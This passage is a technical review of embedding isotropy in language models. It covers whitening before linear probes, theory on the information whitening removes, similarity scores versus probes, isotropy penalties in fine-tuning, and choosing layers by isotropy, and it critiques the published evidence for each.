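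The evidence on classification is harder to interpret. Mu and Viswanath trained four kinds of neural network on five text-classification tasks. The processed vectors did better in 33 of the 40 published comparisons (the paper's count is 34). The average gain was 0.3 points for convolutional networks, 0.9 and 1.4 for two kinds of gated recurrent network, and 4.8 for plain recurrent networks. The largest gain was for a plain recurrent network using GloVe, whose accuracy at telling positive film reviews from negative ones rose from 52.8% to 76.1%. Guessing would give about 50%, so this network had learned almost nothing from the original vectors. The other networks scored 79% or more with the same vectors, so processing probably made training easier rather than adding missing information. Mu and Viswanath also reported the best result among five values of $D$, which favours the processed vectors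 unless they chose $D$ on separate data.

None of these networks is a linear probe. With plenty of data, deleting principal directions lowers a linear regression's $R^2$ only by the part that they supply. For most properties, deleting two or three of 300 directions would probably lower $R^2$ only a little. The drop could be large for word frequency, because the top two directions correlate with it. It can also be large in hidden states, as when *Isotropy Cliffs* removed ten components that probably encoded the model's answer.

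### Whitening before classification

Whitening keeps every direction but rescales it. It subtracts the mean, expresses each vector in principal coordinates, and divides coordinate $i$ by its standard deviation, $\sqrt{\mu_i}$. The four example points have principal coordinates of (±4.24, 0) and (0, ±1.41). Dividing the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1 puts all four points at a distance of 1.41 from the origin, with equal variance in both directions. Rotating the result gives another valid whitening with the same distances and dot products.

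*Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu, 2024) tested five versions of whitening on sentence vectors from eight models. The main classifier had no hidden layer, so it was a linear probe. Whitening lowered its accuracy in 55 of 56 model-dataset combinations. The average loss was 3 to 4 points for models with 768 dimensions, 7 for an OpenAI model with 1,536, and 14 to 15 for three LLaMA-based models with 4,096. Logistic regression and random forests gave the same overall result. Whitening did increase isotropy, raising LLaMA2's IsoScore from near 0 to nearly 1 on a set of film reviews.

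When there are more examples than dimensions, whitening is invertible and can't change the best linear classifier. The losses must therefore come from how the classifier was fitted. The next table compares BERT, which has 768 dimensions, with LLaMA, which has 4,096. Its ratios of examples to dimensions use the full size of each dataset, so the classifiers had somewhat fewer training examples per dimension than the table shows.

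| Dataset | Examples | BERT, examples per dimension | BERT, points lost | LLaMA, examples per dimension | LLaMA, points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR (product reviews) | 3,777 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 29.6 |
| TREC (question types) | 5,956 | 7.8 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 29.5 |
| SST-F (five levels of sentiment) | 8,544 | 11.1 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 11.6 |
| SUBJ (subjective or objective) | 10,002 | 13.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 9.9 |
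| MPQA (positive or negative phrases) | 10,608 | 13.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 10.5 |
| MR (film reviews) | 10,664 | 13.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 11.2 |

LLaMA lost by far the most on the two smallest datasets, and BERT lost less than LLaMA on every one. The pattern fits the earlier formula for unpenalised regression, in which the excess error grows quickly as $N$ approaches $d$. Early stopping can limit this error on the original vectors, but whitening weakens that protection. (The table leaves out MRPC, a paraphrase task. All eight whitened models scored between 65% and 69% on it, about what a classifier would get by calling every pair a paraphrase.)

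On CR, LLaMA's vectors have more dimensions than there are examples, so some eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are zero. Whitening would require dividing by zero, and the printed algorithm has no rule for this case.

One remedy is to drop the directions with the least variance before rescaling the rest. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) whitened Llama-2-7B vectors to help select training examples. It tested seven sizes, from 128 to the full 4,096 dimensions, and 768 worked best. This result is for data selection, not probing, and a probe would lose any information in the dropped directions.

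The order of whitening and choosing which directions to keep matters when the choice isn't based on variance alone. *Frozen Cores Need Task Signal* (2026), which fine-tunes a model through a small number of directions, whitens before choosing them. This beat choosing them without whitening by 2.7 to 17.2 points. Whitening afterwards could only have rescaled the directions that were kept.

### What whitening removes when examples are few

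Wadia and colleagues explain why a linear probe or neural network can fail on whitened data. They consider any model that first multiplies its input by a weight matrix whose initial weights favour no direction. Each step of gradient descent changes those weights by a weighted sum of the training inputs, so its effect on a new example's prediction depends on that example's dot products with the training examples. They prove that the inputs can influence the model's predictions only through the matrix $K$ of dot products between examples.

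If a researcher whitens the training and test examples together without centring, and there are no more examples in total than dimensions, $K$ becomes the identity matrix. Each test example then has a dot product of zero with every training example, so training has no effect on its prediction. Accuracy falls to chance, even if the original classes were far apart. If the researcher calculates the whitening from the training examples alone, the test examples still have some nonzero dot products with them, so the model can generalise a little.

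With more examples than dimensions ($n > d$), whitening removes only part of the information in $K$. Wadia and colleagues count how many numbers are enough to describe everything about $n$ inputs that can affect predictions. For large $d$, the count is roughly $d(n - d/2)$ before whitening and $d(n - d)$ after it. The second is 67% of the first when $n = 2d$ and 95% when $n = 10d$. These counts don't measure how useful the lost information was, but they explain why the problem fades as the sample grows.

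In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, an untrained network converted the images to 512-dimensional vectors. Linear models were then fitted to these vectors, with training stopped at the lowest validation error. When there were fewer examples than dimensions, models trained on jointly whitened data performed at chance. Whitening based on training data alone always gave worse results than no whitening. Models trained on whitened data learned faster, but their best test accuracy was lower. In a three-layer network, a gap of 20% remained even with about ten times as many examples as dimensions.

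LLaMA's accuracy of 60.8% on CR is fairly close to chance, as one would expect if Forooghi and colleagues had whitened all 3,777 examples together. But AnglE-LLaMA, which also has 4,096 dimensions, still scored 72.3% after whitening, so whitening the examples together can't fully explain LLaMA's low score.

Partial whitening can work better. Wadia and colleagues also tested an optimiser that corrects for curvature, which for linear regression is equivalent to whitening the data. Blending it with ordinary gradient descent gave a lower test loss than gradient descent alone at some settings, and took fewer steps. The equivalent for a ridge probe is to divide each principal coordinate by $\sqrt{\mu_i + \epsilon}$ instead of $\sqrt{\mu_i}$. With ridge penalty $\lambda$, the probe then keeps this fraction of the least-squares weight:

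$$\frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i + \lambda(\mu_i + \epsilon)} .$$

If $\epsilon$ is zero, the probe shrinks every direction equally, as with full whitening. If $\epsilon$ is much larger than every eigenvalue, the result is close to ordinary ridge regression with a penalty of $\lambda\epsilon$. A researcher can tune $\epsilon$ on validation data, like the penalty, instead of deciding in advance that the vectors should be isotropic.

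### Why similarity scores and probes respond differently

Forooghi and colleagues also compared the cosine similarity of sentence vectors with human ratings. Whitening improved the match for BERT and LLaMA, even though it made both worse at classification. It did not improve the match for AnglE, SimCSE or the OpenAI model. AnglE and SimCSE had already been fine-tuned to produce useful sentence vectors, so whitening probably undid some of that training.

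Cosine similarity has no weights with which to rescale directions. Take the dot product of two centred vectors $a$ and $b$ in principal coordinates:

$$a^\top b = \sum_i a_i b_i .$$

For independent pairs of vectors, term $i$ has variance $\mu_i^2$, so direction $i$ accounts for this share of the variation in dot products:

$$\frac{\mu_i^2}{\sum_j \mu_j^2} .$$

The top direction of spectrum A holds 57% of the variance but produces 99.9% of the variation in dot products. If that direction encodes word frequency, the dot product mostly compares how common two words are, whatever the other 767 directions contain. Removing or shrinking the direction can then bring out differences in meaning. The participation ratio (PR) is directly relevant because the variance of the dot product divided by the squared total variance is exactly 1/PR. Dividing by the vectors' lengths to get a cosine complicates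 the formula but doesn't add weights for individual directions.

With enough data and no penalty on its weights, a linear probe can put almost no weight on the frequency direction and a large weight on a weak direction that carries the label.

Some probes have no fitted weights and behave more like similarity scores. The simplest uses the difference $\theta$ between the two class means as its direction. In the earlier example, an irrelevant coordinate $a$ has variance 1000, and the label is the sign of $b$, which has variance 0.001. With 1,000 examples, the class means typically differ by about 2 on $a$, purely by chance, and by only 0.063 on $b$. The probe's score then depends almost entirely on $a$, so its accuracy is about 50%.

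*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes a version of this probe that scores a vector by $\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} x$, which is equivalent to whitening both $\theta$ and $x$. In the example, multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ divides the two differences by 1000 and 0.001, giving weights of 0.002 on $a$ and 63 on $b$. The probe then classifies essentially every example correctly. For two classes of equal size, it has the same direction as an unpenalised least-squares probe, because $\theta$ is proportional to the $X_c^\top y_c$ in the least-squares formula. Least squares therefore already includes the correction that whitening adds to similarity scores.

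### Changing isotropy during fine-tuning

Rudman and Eickhoff added an isotropy penalty to the training loss and let it work in either direction. Their method, I-STAR, minimises

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \beta\,(1 - \mathrm{IsoScore}^\star) ,$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. A positive $\beta$ encourages isotropy and a negative one discourages it. The score covers the token vectors of all layers pooled together, with a reference covariance matrix from 250,000 tokens that the method recomputes after every epoch.

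They fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine tasks, including sentiment, paraphrase detection and question answering. They tried six values of $\beta$ from −5 to 5, and the best was negative for all 27 combinations of model and task. With that value, results were better than with ordinary fine-tuning in 21 cases, tied in one and worse in five. The average gain was 0.35 points, and only three gains exceeded one point.

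The consistent sign of $\beta$ is strong evidence that, with this penalty, discouraging isotropy works better than encouraging it. The evidence that discouraging it works better than leaving it alone is weaker, because Rudman and Eickhoff chose among 24 combinations of $\beta$ and the shrinkage parameter. The standard deviation of scores across random seeds was about 0.4 points. If all 24 settings were equally good, noise alone would put the best five-seed average nearly 0.4 points above a typical one. Their description suggests they retrained the models after choosing the settings, which would reduce this bias but might not remove it.

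Encouraging isotropy is also more disruptive than discouraging it. If IsoScore\* starts at 0.05, a $\beta$ of −5 can lower the loss by at most 0.25, by driving the score to zero. A $\beta$ of 5 can lower it by up to 4.75, so the optimiser can reduce the loss far more by changing the vectors at the expense of the task. This larger disruption may account for part of the harm from encouraging isotropy.

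The experiment also does not show what a more isotropic last layer would do, because encouraging isotropy mostly affected early layers and later ones stayed highly anisotropic. The isotropy score pools all layers, so it depends partly on the differences between their mean vectors. I-STAR can therefore change the score by shifting those means relative to one another, without changing the spectrum within any layer.

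Other researchers have reported gains of about the same size from encouraging isotropy. Batra and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2, an image encoder, with a penalty on unequal eigenvalues and a term that keeps class means apart. Accuracy rose on all seven of their image datasets, by an average of 0.4 points. That comparison doesn't test the two terms separately, so the class term could account for the gain.

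The most extensive negative results come from Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2021), in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*. They tested three methods designed to increase isotropy:

- **Cosine regularisation** penalises high cosine similarity between the vectors in the model's output matrix.
- **Spectrum control** pushes the singular values of the output matrix towards a preset, slowly decaying curve.
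- **Flow calibration** learns an invertible map from the model's vectors to an isotropic Gaussian.

In 100 comparisons on the GLUE language tasks, calibrated versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT significantly outperformed the ordinary models twice. If calibration had no effect, a 5% significance threshold would produce about 2.5 such results by chance. Spectrum control often made performance much worse. On CoLA, it made each of the three models give the same answer to every example.

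In translation, spectrum control raised the partition-function ratio from about 0.9 to 1.00 but lowered BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. BLEU fell from 26.2 to 22.9 for English to Romanian and from 22.8 to 16.3 for German to English. Ding and colleagues take this as evidence that performance falls when isotropy rises. But spectrum control sets the absolute as well as the relative sizes of the singular values, so a badly chosen scale could have caused the drop. Cosine regularisation changed neither isotropy nor translation quality significantly, so it provides little evidence about the effect of greater isotropy.

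All of these results concern the accuracy of fine-tuned models. During fine-tuning, the encoder can change what information its vectors contain, and a penalty can affect those changes in many ways. A probe trained on a frozen encoder can use only the information already in the vectors. To study probing, researchers would need to train models with different values of $\beta$, freeze them, and fit the same kinds of probe as in the controlled test of layers. The probed properties should include some that are unrelated to the fine-tuning task.

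### Choosing layers by isotropy

Batra and colleagues' selection method, LOES, first fits a ridge probe to each layer of a frozen model. It picks one layer, then repeatedly adds another that helps predict what the chosen layers do not predict well. Its score includes a redundancy term, alongside the isotropy and class-mean terms, that penalises similarity to the layers already chosen. A classifier then receives the vectors from all the chosen layers.

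They tested the terms separately on two tasks. ModernBERT sorted requests to a digital assistant by topic (MTOP), and wav2vec 2.0 distinguished real speech from fake (ASVspoof). The next table shows accuracy with four selected layers and either 64 or 512 calibration examples. A dash means the paper reports no result.

| Selection rule | MTOP, 64 | MTOP, 512 | ASVspoof, 64 | ASVspoof, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
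| Last layer only (no calibration) | 81.4% | 81.4% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Residual fit | 90.6% | 90.9% | – | 95.5% |
| Residual fit and redundancy | – | 93.0% | – | 97.9% |
| Residual fit and isotropy | 95.9% | – | – | – |
| Full score | 95.9% | 96.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

On MTOP, adding the isotropy term raised accuracy by 5.3 points over residual fit alone, and the remaining terms added almost nothing. On ASVspoof, the redundancy term was enough to reach 97.9%, within 0.4 points of the full score. The paper doesn't test the isotropy term alone on that task.

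LOES only changes which layers the classifier receives, so these gains do not come from making any layer more isotropic. On ASVspoof, the layers selected by residual fit were 8, 10, 11 and 12. The redundancy term changed these to 0, 1, 2 and 8, and the full score gave 0 to 3. Accuracy improved as early layers replaced late ones. The isotropy term may therefore have helped on MTOP because it favoured early layers, not because their spectra made the classifier more accurate.

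Other results in the paper fit this explanation. Layer 3 of ModernBERT alone scored 92.5% on MTOP, 11 points above the last layer. Layers 1 and 21 (the last layer) together scored 95.5%. In a separate run, four randomly chosen layers scored 93.9%, compared with 94.5% for LOES and 78.1% for the last layer. Most of the improvement over the last layer therefore required no isotropy score. The ablation has no error bars, and the last layer's accuracy on this task ranges from 78.1% to 81.4% across the paper's tables.

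The classifier gives each selected layer an adapter that normalises the layer's vector, maps it to 256 numbers and applies a function called GELU. It then combines the outputs of all the adapters. Because GELU is nonlinear, the classifier's accuracy can reflect information that a linear probe would miss.

Training lasted 15 epochs at a fixed initial learning rate, so some layers may have scored badly because they were slower to fit. If so, isotropy could have helped by speeding up training. Fitting tuned linear probes to convergence on the same layers would test this. Comparing the results with those of a rule that chose layers by depth alone would show whether the isotropy term adds anything.

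The method also helps less when the last layer already works well. On MTOP with BERT-base, LOES chose layer 7 when limited to one layer and scored 96.1%, slightly below the last layer's 96.7%. An exhaustive search over all 220 sets of three layers found one that scored 97.8%, compared with 96.7% for the set LOES chose and 95.5% for the last layer in that experiment.
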